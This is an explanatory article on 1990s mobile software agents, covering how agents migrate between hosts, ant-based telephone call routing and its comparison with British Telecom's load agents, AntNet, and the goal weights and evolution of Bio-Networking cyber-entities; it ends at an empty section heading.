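# Emergent coordination among mobile software agents, and the limits of controlling it through goal weights

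## What is a mobile multi-agent system?

A mobile multi-agent system is a group of programs that move between the computers of a network, keep running after each move, and affect one another's work. In the 1990s, engineers proposed using such systems to run telephone and data networks. They hoped that many small programs, each dealing only with the computer it was on, could manage a large network without a central computer directing them.

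Much of the early work was about routing telephone calls. A long-distance call passes through several switching stations, each of which can carry only a limited number of calls at once. If one station on the route is full, the call fails. Telephone companies do not buy enough equipment to connect every call on the busiest imaginable day, so at times some stations fill up while others still have room. Load balancing is the task of steering calls towards the stations that have room.

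### The basic terms

The Object Management Group's industry standard, *Mobile Agent Facility V1.0* (2000), defines an agent as a program that "acts autonomously on behalf of a person or organization". For example, a program at a switching station can count the calls in progress and divert new ones when the station is nearly full, without an engineer telling it when to act. Today the word "agent" often refers to programs built on large language models, but the agents of the 1990s were far simpler. Some consisted of a handful of rules and a few stored numbers.

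The program just described stays at its station, but a mobile agent can move to another computer with its data and continue running there. According to *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research* (Kotz, Gray and Rus, 2002), mobile agents usually control their own movement through instructions in their code, whereas an outside program normally moves other kinds of mobile code. A simple example is an agent that travels from station to station, keeping a record of the busiest one so far.

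Agents visit and run on computers or switches called hosts. In a telephone network, each switching station is a host. Engineers call hosts nodes when they draw the network as a graph, with points joined by lines. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system, and the result it wants from the system as a whole is the system-level objective. In the telephone network, the operator is the telephone company, and its objective is for few calls to fail.

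A local interaction is an agent's reaction to its current host and to the other agents or traces it finds there. An agent might arrive at a station, read that it is 90 per cent full, and lower the station's rating as a stopping point for future calls, with no information about the rest of the country. Agents can also affect each other without being on the same host at the same time. In *Cooperating Mobile Agents for Dynamic Network Routing*, Minar, Kramer and Maes give every node a shared block of memory where agents leave information for later visitors. Coordination through marks left in a shared environment is called stigmergy. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 for the way termites build, in which each insect responds to the work already done where it stands. The station's lowered rating is such a mark if the next agent to arrive reads it and takes another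 route.

When hundreds of agents do this all day, calls can end up spread fairly evenly over the network, even though no agent has a plan for that spread. This is emergent coordination, meaning system-wide order that arises from local interactions and isn't written into any agent's program.

### How a running program moves

The agent looking for the busiest station, for example, has visited twelve stations and is about to leave for station 13. The highest load it has found so far is 92 per cent, at station 7.

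A mobile agent has to stop running before it moves. In Telescript, a programming language that the company General Magic designed for mobile agents, an agent starts a trip with the instruction "go". White (1996) explains in *Mobile Agent White Paper* that this instruction requires a "ticket", a piece of data giving the destination and the other terms of the trip, such as the latest time of arrival. When the agent reaches the instruction, the host suspends it so that its memory does not change during packing.

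The host then packs the agent into a string of bytes, a process called serialization. The package holds the agent's code and its data: twelve stations visited, 92 per cent, station 7. In the most complete form of migration, it also holds what the Object Management Group calls the execution state. This includes the program counter, which marks the next instruction to run, and the stack, which records the procedures the agent has begun but not finished.

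The package crosses the network like any other data. If it can't get through, perhaps because the line to station 13 is down, the "go" instruction fails and the agent's code has to handle the failure, for instance by trying another station.

Telescript groups hosts into regions, each run by one organisation. An agent can enter a new region only if the region it left can prove on whose behalf the agent acts. Each agent also carries a permit, which lists the instructions it may execute and limits how much of a resource it may use. These measures protect the host from the agent, but protecting the agent from the host is much harder because, as Kotz and colleagues point out, a host must be able to read and alter an agent to run it. The risk is smaller for a telephone company that owns all its stations than for a shopper whose agent visits strangers' computers.

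Finally, the new host rebuilds the agent and starts it again. Lange's *Mobile Objects and Mobile Agents* describes how Agent Tcl, a system from Dartmouth College, does this. A server on the destination machine opens a fresh execution environment, loads the agent's state into it, and resumes the agent exactly where it left off. The travelling agent now reads the load at station 13 and compares it with 92.

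Not every system restores an agent's execution state after a move. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, use the term strong mobility for moving the execution state along with the code. Under weak mobility, the code and perhaps some data move without the execution state, so the program has to start afresh on arrival. Programmers wrote most later mobile-agent systems in Java, which supports only weak mobility. They therefore had to save an agent's progress in ordinary variables and write extra code to resume from it.

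A message, unlike an agent, carries data to a program that is already at the destination, and that program does the work. White gives the example of a user who wants to delete all files older than two months from a distant computer. With messages alone, the user's computer requests the list of files and their ages, receives it, and then sends one request and receives one reply for each file to be deleted. Deleting n files therefore takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 202 for a hundred files. An agent needs only the message that carries it there, because it examines and deletes the files on the spot.

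Copying a program also differs from migration because a fresh copy starts from its first instruction. A fresh copy of the searching agent, installed at station 13, would have no record of the twelve stations already visited. People had been downloading programs over networks for twenty years or more when White wrote, and the new idea was "moving programs while they run, rather than before". Migration also duplicates the program's bytes at the new host, but the old host discards its version and only the new one continues the task.

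### Why engineers wanted mobile agents

Networks were traditionally managed from the centre. Machines reported their condition to a management computer, which worked out what each should do and sent back instructions. Minar and colleagues argue that this arrangement scales badly because management computers become bottlenecks as the number of machines they serve grows. If a management computer fails, or the other machines lose contact with it, everything that depends on it is disrupted. Carzaniga and colleagues note that a management computer that takes part in every exchange can easily become congested when the network has a fault, which is just when everybody needs it.

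*Mobile Agents for Network Management*, by Bieszczad, Pagurek and White, describes networks with so many kinds of equipment that the staff running them needed ever more knowledge and training, and had to collect and analyse large amounts of data before they could act.

Mobile agents were expected to do much of this work where the data was stored. To find the busiest point in a network, a central computer must collect a reading from every host, while a travelling agent needs to carry only the highest reading so far. The reduction in traffic depends on the task. An agent that must bring back everything it finds grows with each stop, and Carzaniga and colleagues showed that total traffic can then increase. Lange adds that agents can keep working while the computer that sent them is disconnected, and can leave a host that is about to shut down.

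Enthusiasts often conflated two arguments, one against central control and one for programs that travel. Fixed programs in every station, exchanging messages with their neighbours, would also work without a central controller. Some researchers accepted this early on. Carzaniga and colleagues quote with approval an earlier paper by Harrison and others, which held that anything a mobile agent does can be done by other means. On that view, the case for mobile agents rests on speed, cost and ease of programming.

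The work on telephone networks began at British Telecom's laboratories at Martlesham Heath, near Ipswich. Appleby and Steward (1994), in *Mobile Software Agents for Control in Telecommunications Networks*, proposed using mobile agents to control distributed systems. They argued that the result could be "intrinsically robust and adaptable" if the agents' programmers followed suitable guidelines.

In November of the same year the two engineers presented a version that drew on the organisation of ants and other social insects. Steward and Appleby (1994), in *Mobile software agents for control of distributed systems*, reported using a group of mobile agents to control congestion in a circuit-switched network, where a call occupies capacity at every station on its route until it ends. An undated press report by Tech Monitor describes "parent" agents that look for trouble spots and create "worker"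 agents there. According to the report, the project was hoped to lead to shorter programs and a lower risk of total network failure, and Steward estimated that it would be in practical use within two to three years. Later researchers built on the proposal. Bonabeau, Henaux and colleagues (1998), for example, present their routing method as its successor.

General-purpose platforms appeared in the same period. Carzaniga and colleagues call Telescript, released in 1994, the first mobile agent system. IBM developed Aglets, probably the most popular of the Java-based systems. By 2000, a list kept at the University of Stuttgart contained 72 mobile agent systems, though hardly any found lasting commercial use.

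General Magic's typical agent ran an errand for one person, such as buying theatre tickets in an electronic marketplace, and the user could judge it by whether it came back with the tickets. At British Telecom, many agents served one operator, and what mattered was the state of the whole network, which is hard to judge from the performance of any single agent.

### Distributed, decentralised and emergent

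"Distributed", "decentralised" and "emergent" describe separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. Writers on these systems often use the words almost interchangeably.

A system is distributed if its parts run on several computers, whether or not its control is centralized. Minar and colleagues give the example of the mobile phone network, where the phones are numerous and constantly moving but a fixed grid of towers manages all their communications. Control can also be central in a system with mobile agents, as it would be if a single agent visited every switching station and rewrote every routing table. Tech Monitor reported that the British Telecom agents could imitate central control, distributed control, or anything in between.

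A system has no central controller if no single part directs the rest while it runs. Its behaviour is not necessarily emergent, though. Suppose engineers give every station in a network a fixed table listing the next station on the shortest route to each destination, and then leave the network alone. No station directs the others, but anyone can read the route of every call from the tables.

Emergence is the hardest of the three to define. Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005), in *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, concede that no definition is commonly accepted. They require, among other things, a pattern that an observer can recognise in the whole but could not have derived from the properties of the parts. This test is stricter than asking whether any agent's program specifies the pattern, and it makes emergence depend partly on what the observer can work out. One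 of their examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. A shape called a glider travels across the grid, although the rules don't specify gliders. The game can run on one ordinary computer, so it need not be distributed.

Emergent behaviour can also appear under a central controller. For example, a telephone network might take all its routes from one computer. On a busy evening some calls fail, the callers redial at once, the extra attempts fill more stations, and more calls fail. Nobody programmed this surge, and no caller intends it. It is unwelcome, but Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues state explicitly that emergent behaviour may be desirable or undesirable.

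The agents that researchers proposed for telephone networks were meant to combine all three properties, with the emergent behaviour benefiting the operator. Minar and colleagues, who support the approach, acknowledge that collections of cooperating agents are hard to model mathematically and therefore hard to reason about. They call this the "unprovability" problem, and reply that proofs are hard to obtain for any design on a real network, because machines can fail or lose contact at any moment. The reply is fair, but an operator deciding whether to switch on such a system still needs to know how order arises among agents that each see only one host at a time. Control is also difficult, because the operator can change only the settings of individual agents but wants a result from the network as a whole. If the operator cannot predict that result mathematically, it has to rely on test runs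 and work out how much it can infer about future calls from successful tests.

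## How do agents that see one host at a time produce order across a network?

Ant-based control is a method of routing telephone calls in which hundreds of small mobile agents keep adjusting the tables that calls follow. Ruud Schoonderwoerd developed it in the mid-1990s with colleagues at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol. His Delft University of Technology thesis, *Collective Intelligence for Network Control* (1996), describes the method at length. *Ant-like agents for load balancing in telecommunications networks* (Schoonderwoerd, Holland and Bruten, 1997) gives a shorter account with the main experiments.

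The agents were modelled on the way ants find short routes to food. Many species leave trails of pheromone, a chemical that other ants in the colony tend to follow. Bonabeau and colleagues recount an experiment in which biologists joined a nest to a food source by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The first ants chose a branch at random. Those on the short branch got back sooner, so later ants found more pheromone on that side, followed it and added more. In most runs the colony ended up on the short branch, although no ant had compared the two.

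In the telephone version, mobile agents replace the ants, and the trail is a set of numbers stored on each host.

### How an ant changes a table

Ant-based control uses a pheromone table in place of an ordinary routing table, which names a single next host for each destination. Each row of the pheromone table covers one destination and gives every neighbour a probability of being the next stop. In a network of 30 hosts, the table of a host with four neighbours has 29 rows of four entries, and the entries in each row add up to 1.

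On an invented map, the host at Birmingham has links to Manchester, Sheffield and Oxford. Its row for Leeds has the values 0.5 for Manchester, 0.3 for Sheffield and 0.2 for Oxford.

At every time step of the simulation, each host launches one ant towards a randomly chosen destination. Suppose an ant leaves Leeds for Southampton and reaches Birmingham from Sheffield, four time steps after its launch. The ant first raises the Sheffield entry in Birmingham's row for Leeds, because its own trip is evidence that Leeds lies four steps away in that direction. It then picks its next stop at random, using the probabilities in the row for Southampton. If that row gives Oxford 0.8, the ant has an 80 per cent chance of going there. When the ant reaches Southampton, it updates one last table, and the host deletes the ant.

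An ant travelling from Leeds to Southampton marks the way to Leeds. When it reaches Birmingham, its age shows how long the trip from Leeds took, but nothing shows how long the rest of the trip will take. Calls can use the links in both directions, so the ant's path in reverse is a route to Leeds. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues considered sending each ant to its destination and then back along the same path to mark it, but the ant would have had to remember every host on the way. In the scheme they chose, an ant carries only its age, starting point and destination.

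The size of the change depends on the ant's age, counted in time steps since its launch:

increase = 0.08/age + 0.005

If p is an entry's old value, the strengthened entry becomes (p + increase)/(1 + increase), and every other entry in the row becomes p/(1 + increase). Dividing every entry by 1 + increase keeps the row's total at 1.

For the ant of age 4, the increase is 0.02 + 0.005, or 0.025. The Sheffield entry rises from 0.3 to about 0.317, while Manchester falls from 0.5 to about 0.488 and Oxford from 0.2 to about 0.195. An ant that had wandered for 20 steps before arriving from Sheffield would have raised the Sheffield entry only to 0.306.

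The same ant raises a small entry more than a large one. An increase of 0.025 adds about 0.020 to an entry of 0.2, but only 0.002 to an entry of 0.9. A neglected route can therefore recover quickly once ants begin to arrive by it. Entries that shrink never quite reach zero, because each update only divides them by a number slightly above 1.

Calls follow a stricter routing rule than ants do. A call from Birmingham to Leeds always goes to the neighbour with the largest entry, which at this point is Manchester. The host at Manchester applies the same rule, and so on until the call reaches Leeds or fails at a full host.

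The ants' small changes can therefore have no effect on calls for some time and then divert all new calls at once. In the example, eight ants of age 4 arriving in a row from Sheffield would raise Sheffield's entry above Manchester's, and every new call to Leeds would then go through Sheffield. In practice, ants also arrive from Manchester and push the entries the other way.

### How congestion diverts calls

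The rules so far favour short routes and take no account of how busy a host is. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues brought congestion in by having busy hosts hold ants back. The delay, in time steps, is

delay = 80·exp(−0.075s)

where s is the host's spare capacity and exp is the exponential function. Schoonderwoerd's thesis defines spare capacity as the percentage of the host's capacity that is still free, and Bonabeau and colleagues, who programmed the method again themselves, use the same unit. A full host thus holds an ant for 80 steps. With 10 per cent of its capacity free it holds the ant for about 38 steps, with 25 per cent free for about 12, and with half free for about 2. An empty host causes practically no delay. The curve is steepest where it matters most: a drop from 10 to 5 per cent free adds 17 steps, while a drop from 55 to 50 per cent adds less than one.

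Suppose Sheffield fills up until only 10 per cent of its capacity is free. The ant from Leeds, which would have reached Birmingham at age 4, now waits 38 steps in Sheffield and arrives at age 42. The formula then gives an increase of about 0.007 instead of 0.025, so the ant strengthens the Sheffield entry just over a quarter as much.

The wait in Sheffield also gives the Manchester route a temporary advantage. While some ants from Leeds are held up there, others reach Birmingham through Manchester, and each one raises the Manchester entry and lowers the Sheffield one. This advantage fades as the delayed ants start to come out, but the penalty for age lasts as long as the congestion does.

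Birmingham's entry for Sheffield falls because ants from that direction arrive late, without any report that Sheffield is busy. Once the entry for Manchester is larger, calls to Leeds go through Manchester. As calls in Sheffield end and fewer new ones arrive, its host empties, its delays shorten, and its entry at Birmingham can recover. Calls determine the load on the hosts, the load determines how long ants wait, and the ants update the tables that route the next calls. This loop balances the load, although each update uses only what one ant carries and what one host stores.

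The researchers arrived at the numbers in the delay formula by trial and error.

### Why short routes win before any calls arrive

At the start of a simulation, all the entries in a row are equal, so the tables contain no usable routes. A call placed then could loop, using up capacity until a host on the loop was full. The researchers therefore let the ants run on an empty network for 250 time steps before admitting any calls.

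Even without congestion, the tables come to favour short routes. Ants that happen to take a short route reach distant hosts first, and their marks start to guide others while the remaining ants are still on their way. Ants on short routes are also younger when they arrive, so they make larger changes to the tables. A long route passes through more junctions, and since the ants scatter at each one, few follow any particular long route to its end.

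The preference then reinforces itself. Ants travelling from Leeds to Southampton strengthen the entries that lead to Leeds, and ants travelling from Southampton to Leeds tend to follow those entries. On their way, they strengthen the entries that lead to Southampton, which guide the next ants from Leeds. So calls between two hosts tend to take the same route in both directions.

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly freezing the tables and sending a test ant between every pair of hosts. On their 30-host network, the average trip fell from over 40 links to under 4 within 1,000 time steps. The shortest possible average was 3.07. They concede that a few agents running a conventional shortest-path calculation would have found the exact answer much more efficiently, but say they wanted to show how good a result such minimal agents could produce.

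A preference that reinforces itself can also become too strong. In the bridge experiment, when the biologists opened the short branch half an hour after the long one, the ants stayed on the long branch because it already carried a trail. A pheromone table can get stuck in the same way, with one entry close to 1 and the rest close to 0. To prevent this, the researchers gave each ant a small probability, 5 per cent in some of the main experiments, of ignoring the table and choosing a neighbour at random. The ants then keep testing routes that look useless, so the tables hold some information about them if the preferred route fills up. Random movement makes routes slightly longer at first, so ants that used it ran for 500 steps before any calls arrived.

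An appendix to the thesis shows how serious freezing can be. Calls ran only between two end points, through either of two middle hosts, and there were enough calls on average to fill both. When ants without random movement had run for 5,000 steps before the first calls, the tables had become fixed on one of the routes and 27.1 per cent of calls failed. Making 10 per cent of the ants' choices random cut the figure to 6.9 per cent. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but the gap is large.

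### The British Telecom design

Two years earlier, Appleby and Steward had proposed agents at British Telecom that also worked without a central controller, but each agent did far more. According to Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, the guidelines meant to make the system robust called for a reasonably large number of agents that did not communicate directly and could change their own tasks and numbers. Appleby and Steward borrowed the system's layered structure from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots by getting one simple behaviour to work and then adding another on top of it.

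The lower layer consisted of load agents, the "workers" of Tech Monitor's report. A load agent starts at one host and recalculates the routes to it from every other host. It visits the hosts, notes how much capacity each has free, and works outwards from its starting point using a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. In the original design, the best route was the one whose fullest host had the most room left. The agent would choose a route whose fullest host was 60 per cent full over a shorter one through a host that was 75 per cent full. It writes its results into the hosts' ordinary routing tables and stops when it has covered the whole network, by which time its earliest readings may be out of date.

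Parent agents, the upper layer, wander the network at random, recording how full each host is and how much traffic it attracts. In Schoonderwoerd's version, when a parent agent finds a host fuller than the average of its last 60 visits, it travels to the host that receives the most calls, since traffic towards that host is the likely cause. It launches a load agent there unless one is already at work. The British Telecom plan also included fixed programs on the hosts to replace crashed parent agents and keep the number of parent agents at the right level. Schoonderwoerd left these out because agents did not crash in the simulation.

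The original load agents could interfere with one another even when each one calculated correctly. They wrote routes towards the hosts they had just visited, so two agents could write routes to the same destination at the same time, using readings taken at different moments. The entries would then mix the two agents' routes, and a call could go round in a circle. Circular routes appeared in Schoonderwoerd's simulations after a few thousand time steps. In the repaired version, each load agent writes only the routes to its own starting host, and a flag on that host keeps a second load agent from starting there.

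A single faulty agent can do much more damage in the load-agent design than under the ant rules. Even the youngest possible ant can raise an entry by no more than about 0.08, and only in the rows for the host that launched it. Later ants soon dilute the change, and if an ant disappears, another leaves the same host one step later. A load agent with corrupted data can misdirect every call bound for its starting host, from anywhere in the network. If it crashes, its flag stays up and blocks any replacement until something detects the crash.

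That is a good argument for ants, but Schoonderwoerd and colleagues did not test it by making agents fail. The argument also covers only isolated faults. All the ants follow the same update rule, so a mistake in the rule would damage every table in the network.

The ants also have practical advantages. An ant carries only a few numbers, whereas a load agent carries tables of readings. Parent agents launch more load agents as the network fills, which adds traffic when there is least room for it, whereas congestion slows the ants. But the ant system needs hundreds of agents where the British Telecom design needs tens, and its hosts must store larger tables and draw many more random numbers.

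### The two designs compared

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested both designs in a simulation of a 30-host network with the layout of a real British Telecom network, which Appleby and Steward had also used. Each host could carry 40 calls at once, and the links between hosts had unlimited capacity. On average, one new call began at each time step and lasted 170 steps, so about 170 calls were in progress at any time. If every call took the shortest route, the hosts would be about 58 per cent full on average. The network therefore had spare capacity overall, and the number of failed calls depended largely on how evenly the calls were spread.

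Results varied greatly from one random pattern of calls to another, and the simulations were too slow to run hundreds of times. The researchers therefore generated ten patterns, each of which made some hosts busier than others, and drew from each a sequence of calls lasting 15,000 time steps. They ran every system on the same ten sequences, allowing it to adapt during the first half of each and counting its failed calls in the second. This let them compare the systems pair by pair, since an unusually difficult sequence would affect all of them.

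In further runs, the call pattern changed halfway through, so each system had adapted to one pattern and then had to handle another. The table gives the average share of calls that failed in the second half.

| Routing method | Same call pattern throughout | Call pattern changed halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortest routes | 12.57% | 12.53% |
| Original mobile agents | 9.19% | 9.24% |
| Improved mobile agents | 4.22% | 4.41% |
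| Ants, no random movement | 1.79% | 2.72% |
| Ants, 5% random movement | 1.99% | 2.56% |

The "original" mobile agents already include the fix for circular routes. The improved agents also define the best route differently, because the first definition produced needlessly long routes that used up capacity on many hosts. They add up the squares of the loads on the hosts along each route and choose the route with the smallest total, which favours short routes that avoid very full hosts.

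With an unchanged pattern, the ants lost an average of 134 calls out of about 7,500, against 316 for the improved mobile agents and 943 for fixed routes. Across all ten sequences, the ants' worst result (204 lost calls) was slightly better than the improved agents' best (214). The differences between fixed routes, original agents, improved agents and ants were all statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, meaning differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the methods were equally good.

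A change in the pattern of calls hurt the ants more than the mobile agents. Without random movement, the ants' failure rate rose from 1.79 to 2.72 per cent, while the improved agents' rate hardly changed. Failures jumped immediately after the change, then declined as new ants updated the tables. Load agents recovered much faster because each one calculates its routes from fresh readings. Even so, the ants lost fewer calls than the improved agents on all ten sequences.

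Random movement made little difference on this network. It slightly increased failures when the pattern stayed the same. After the pattern changed, it seemed to help, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The ants outperformed the load agents, even though a load agent surveys the whole network and calculates the best routes from what it finds. Schoonderwoerd's explanation is that load agents react too strongly to temporary conditions. A load agent may send calls on a long detour around a host that is only briefly full. The detour then takes up capacity on several other hosts, which causes new failures and further detours. A pheromone table combines the trips of many ants over time, so it reflects the usual load as well as the current one, and it also records alternative routes. The thesis presents this explanation as a belief rather than a finding, but it is consistent with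 the tables' good performance in runs where the researchers stopped the ants halfway.

### How far the results carry

The experiment shows that simple local rules can balance the load of a fairly complicated network, and do it better than one reasonable design that relies on elaborate calculation. That was far from obvious before anyone had tried it. But the results come from one simulated network, with settings the researchers chose by hand.

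The statistical test gives good reason to expect the ants to win again on an eleventh sequence of calls generated in the same way for the same 30 hosts, but it does not show how they would do on a network with a different layout. In the thesis's tests on very small networks, the mobile agents did better than the ants. In one of them, calls could pass through any of three middle hosts, and mobile agents lost 4.2 per cent of calls against 8.4 per cent for ants without random movement. Schoonderwoerd concluded that direct calculation suits simple layouts and ants suit complex ones. That may well be right, but the evidence about complex layouts comes from a single network.

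The comparison is also limited because the same team tuned both designs by hand, and British Telecom's engineers might have got better results from their own agents. The engineers had published few details of their system and only one numerical example, so the team had no established version to compare with. The team also did not explore the ant system's settings systematically. According to the thesis, most choices rested on a relatively small number of experiments, and it was unclear how the number of ants, the strength of their marks or the length of the delays affected the results.

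The simulation also left out much of what makes real networks hard to run. No host or line broke down, and nobody added new ones. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues list these conditions as further work, along with a comparison with the adaptive routing methods that telephone companies had recently begun to use. The 12.57 per cent figure for fixed routes is a weak benchmark because, as Bonabeau and colleagues point out, hardly any network kept its routes completely fixed.

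Their own study provides some independent support, since they rebuilt the ant system on the same 30-host layout with the same settings and it worked again. They then made each ant update more of the table. In the earlier example, the ant from Leeds would strengthen the Sheffield entry at Birmingham in the row for every host it had passed, as well as in the row for Leeds. The increase for each row depends on the time since the ant visited that host. These "smart" ants lost significantly fewer calls than the simple ones, especially just after the call pattern changed.

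Bonabeau and colleagues were nevertheless cautious about using the method. They called the model network an obvious oversimplification and wanted proof that the system would not "fall apart" under some rare combination of conditions, for instance by sending messages round in endless circles. Schoonderwoerd had seen circular routes in the ant system only when random movement was extremely high or the ants had too little time to prepare the tables. These observations are reassuring about the settings used, but they don't prove that the system would never fail under other conditions.

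### AntNet

In *AntNet*, Di Caro and Dorigo (1998) applied the idea to data networks, which divide messages into packets that can travel by different routes. An AntNet agent waits in the same queues as the packets and records each host it visits and how long it took to get there. At the destination it hands this record to a second agent, which returns along the same path and updates the tables, making larger changes if the trip was fast compared with recent trips to the same place. Each packet's next host is also chosen partly at random, which spreads the packets over several good routes. Di Caro and Dorigo compared AntNet with five other routing methods on simulated networks of 8, 14 and 57 hosts. In light traffic, all six methods performed about equally well. On the largest network, modelled on a Japanese one, the other methods' delays in heavy traffic were roughly ten times as long as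 AntNet's. In one set of tests on the 14-host network, however, two of the other methods delivered about 10 per cent more data than AntNet, though with delays about 50 per cent longer. One of the five methods was a simplified version of OSPF, a standard routing method on the Internet. Di Caro and Dorigo acknowledge that the simplification put it at a disadvantage, because the administrators of real networks adjust OSPF's settings to the traffic they expect. As in the telephone simulations, no host or link failed.

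## What do an agent's goal weights do?

A goal weight is a number that sets how much one consideration counts when an agent chooses an action. Many mobile agents, unlike the ants in ant-based control, have to balance competing considerations. For example, a move might bring an agent closer to users but onto a more expensive host. An operator who wants agents to avoid expensive hosts can increase the weight on cost, which looks like a direct way to steer the system.

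The Bio-Networking Architecture, which Tatsuya Suda's group at the University of California, Irvine, began developing in the late 1990s, relies heavily on such weights. *The Bio-Networking Architecture* (Wang and Suda, 2000) describes a website made up of many mobile agents called cyber-entities, each carrying a copy of the same page. Users pay a cyber-entity for each request in a currency called energy, which is just a number in an account, and the cyber-entity pays its host for processor time, memory and network capacity. When the account is empty, the host stops running the cyber-entity and frees its memory. A cyber-entity can also migrate to a neighbouring host, copy itself, or shut down before its energy runs out, and weights govern all three decisions.

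### The decision rule

Each cyber-entity has a timer that regularly prompts it to consider its possible actions. For each action it has a set of factors, which are pieces of code that turn something it can sense into a number. It multiplies each factor F by its weight W, adds up the results, and acts if the sum exceeds a threshold:

W₁F₁ + W₂F₂ + … + WₙFₙ > threshold

In an invented example, a cyber-entity evaluates a move to a neighbouring host. The demand factor is 0.6 with a weight of 1.0, and the cost factor is 0.5 with a weight of −0.8. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which exceeds a threshold of 0.15, so the cyber-entity moves. If the operator changes the cost weight to −1.0, the sum falls to 0.1 and the cyber-entity stays.

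The decision flips only when the cost weight reaches −0.9. A hundred identical cyber-entities facing the same conditions would all switch at that point, so a tiny change in the weight could reduce the number that move from a hundred to none.

On a real network, conditions differ from host to host. If the cost factor were 0.5 everywhere but demand varied, changing the weight from −0.8 to −1.0 would affect only cyber-entities with a demand factor between about 0.55 and 0.65. That could be three of the hundred or eighty, and the operator can't tell how many from the weights.

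Wang and Suda reduced the risk of cyber-entities acting at the same time by separating their timers by random intervals. A cyber-entity that checks later may find that others have already moved and conditions have changed. If conditions haven't changed, it makes the same choice as the others, only later.

### The weights the researchers chose

Wang and Suda began with a cyber-entity that could only copy itself, and added factors as problems appeared. They found the weights by rough calculation and trial and error. Their most developed version used these:

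| Action and threshold | Factor | Effect on the action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself (9.9) | High or rising request rate | Encourages | 1.0 |
| Copy itself (9.9) | Too little stored energy | Discourages | 0.8 |
| Copy itself (9.9) | Contact with fewer than two others | Encourages | 1.8 |
| Shut down (9.0) | Low request rate | Encourages | 1.0 |
| Shut down (9.0) | Recent creation | Discourages | 1.0 |
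| Shut down (9.0) | Contact with fewer than two others | Discourages | 10.0 |
| Shut down (9.0) | Less energy than most of its contacts | Encourages | 0.3 |
| Migrate (40.0) | Share of requests coming from the neighbour's direction | Encourages | 1.0 |
| Migrate (40.0) | Recent migration | Discourages | 6.5 |
| Migrate (40.0) | Another cyber-entity on the same host | Encourages | 9.0 |

All these weights are positive, because a factor that discourages an action returns a negative number. A weight's effect also depends on the range of its factor. In Wang and Suda's example, the request-rate factor runs from 0 to 20 and has a weight of 1.0, so it can add at most 20 to the sum. The stored-energy factor runs from −100 to 0 and has a weight of 0.8, so it can subtract as much as 80 and outweigh the request-rate factor despite its smaller weight. The researchers added the stored-energy factor because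 some cyber-entities had given so much energy to a copy that they died immediately afterwards.

Other factors also corrected side effects of earlier ones. A new cyber-entity has not yet received any requests, so the low-request factor alone would often shut it down at birth. Migration needed similar corrections. *A Biological Approach to Network Computing* (Fehlig, 1999) describes an early cyber-entity from the same group that could not move again within ten minutes or return to a host within an hour of leaving it. It also had to favour the same neighbour for a set time before moving there. These rules kept it from shuttling between hosts or reacting to every brief change.

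Wang and Suda tested their cyber-entities on a simulated network of 50 hosts over one day, with demand peaking at 150 users in the morning. They measured success by utility, the energy all cyber-entities collected minus the energy they spent. The benchmark was a form of central control in which the simulator knew where every user was and added, moved and removed cyber-entities instantly, without spending energy.

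In the first test, the users' distance from the service did not affect what they paid. The original cyber-entities had no rule for shutting down, so the extra copies made for the morning peak stayed on all day, and the entities spent 399.5 million units while collecting 399.3 million. After identifying this fault, the designers added shutdown and stored-energy factors. The new version collected slightly more and spent only 127.1 million. Its utility was 94.9 per cent of the benchmark's, close to what the designers wanted.

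Wang and Suda found the migration factors much more complicated to choose than the others, and thought their migration weights were probably not the best possible. They hoped that evolution would eventually produce better ones.

### How weights change without the operator

When a cyber-entity copies itself, a random mutation may change a weight in the copy. Two cyber-entities can also produce a child with a mixture of their weights, which is called crossover. Cyber-entities whose weights lead them to gain plenty of energy can produce more offspring, while those that waste energy tend to die out.

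Suppose an operator gives every cyber-entity a cost weight of −0.8, and a mutation changes it to −0.5 in one copy. That copy moves to expensive hosts that the others avoid. If the users there pay enough to cover the cost, it prospers and passes on its weight. After some generations, most of the population may have −0.5, and there might be no entities left with the operator's original value.

Suzuki, Nakano and Suda, in *Design and Implementation of the Bio-Networking Architecture*, simulated this kind of evolution on a grid of 64 hosts. Their migration rule had four factors:

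- request rate, which drew cyber-entities towards users (weight 1.0)
- resource cost, which drew them towards cheaper hosts (0.5)
- population density, which drove them away from hosts that were filling up (1.0)
- wandering, which made them choose a host at random (0.5).

The migration threshold was 2.0. The reproduction rule had a single factor, request rate, with a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, so reproduction began once the request rate exceeded 5. These were only starting values.

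The first cyber-entities started at the centre of the grid with 10,000 units of energy. Users never moved, and each host with users produced requests at a constant rate of between 5 and 30 per second. Each request went to the nearest cyber-entity and earned it 10 units. A cyber-entity took 0.2 seconds to process a request, so the busiest host needed six of them to keep up. Hosts charged 5 units for computing resources and 100 for each action, and a parent gave its child 3,000 units. Every cyber-entity died at the age of one simulated hour, so after that the starting weights remained only if they had been passed on to offspring.

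The designers kept some influence over the direction of evolution by setting performance requirements in advance. A cyber-entity looked for a partner on its own host or nearby, and chose based on how long requests waited, how far they travelled and how efficiently each candidate used energy. If it fell short of the energy requirement, for instance, it could favour an energy-efficient partner.

As the simulation went on, the cyber-entities earned more energy, responded faster and moved closer to users, and their number stabilized. Evolution produced cyber-entities that migrated actively and so found new users. Because the users stayed where they were, the tendency to migrate weakened once the cyber-entities had found them, so no single setting would have suited the whole run.

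*Self-organizing network services with evolutionary adaptation* (Nakano and Suda, 2005) also reports simulations in which evolving agents adapted to their network. The evidence came from simulations because the group's platform for running cyber-entities on real computers did not yet support mutation or crossover (Suzuki and Suda, 2005, *A Middleware Platform for a Biologically Inspired Network Architecture*).

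### Choosing one action at a time

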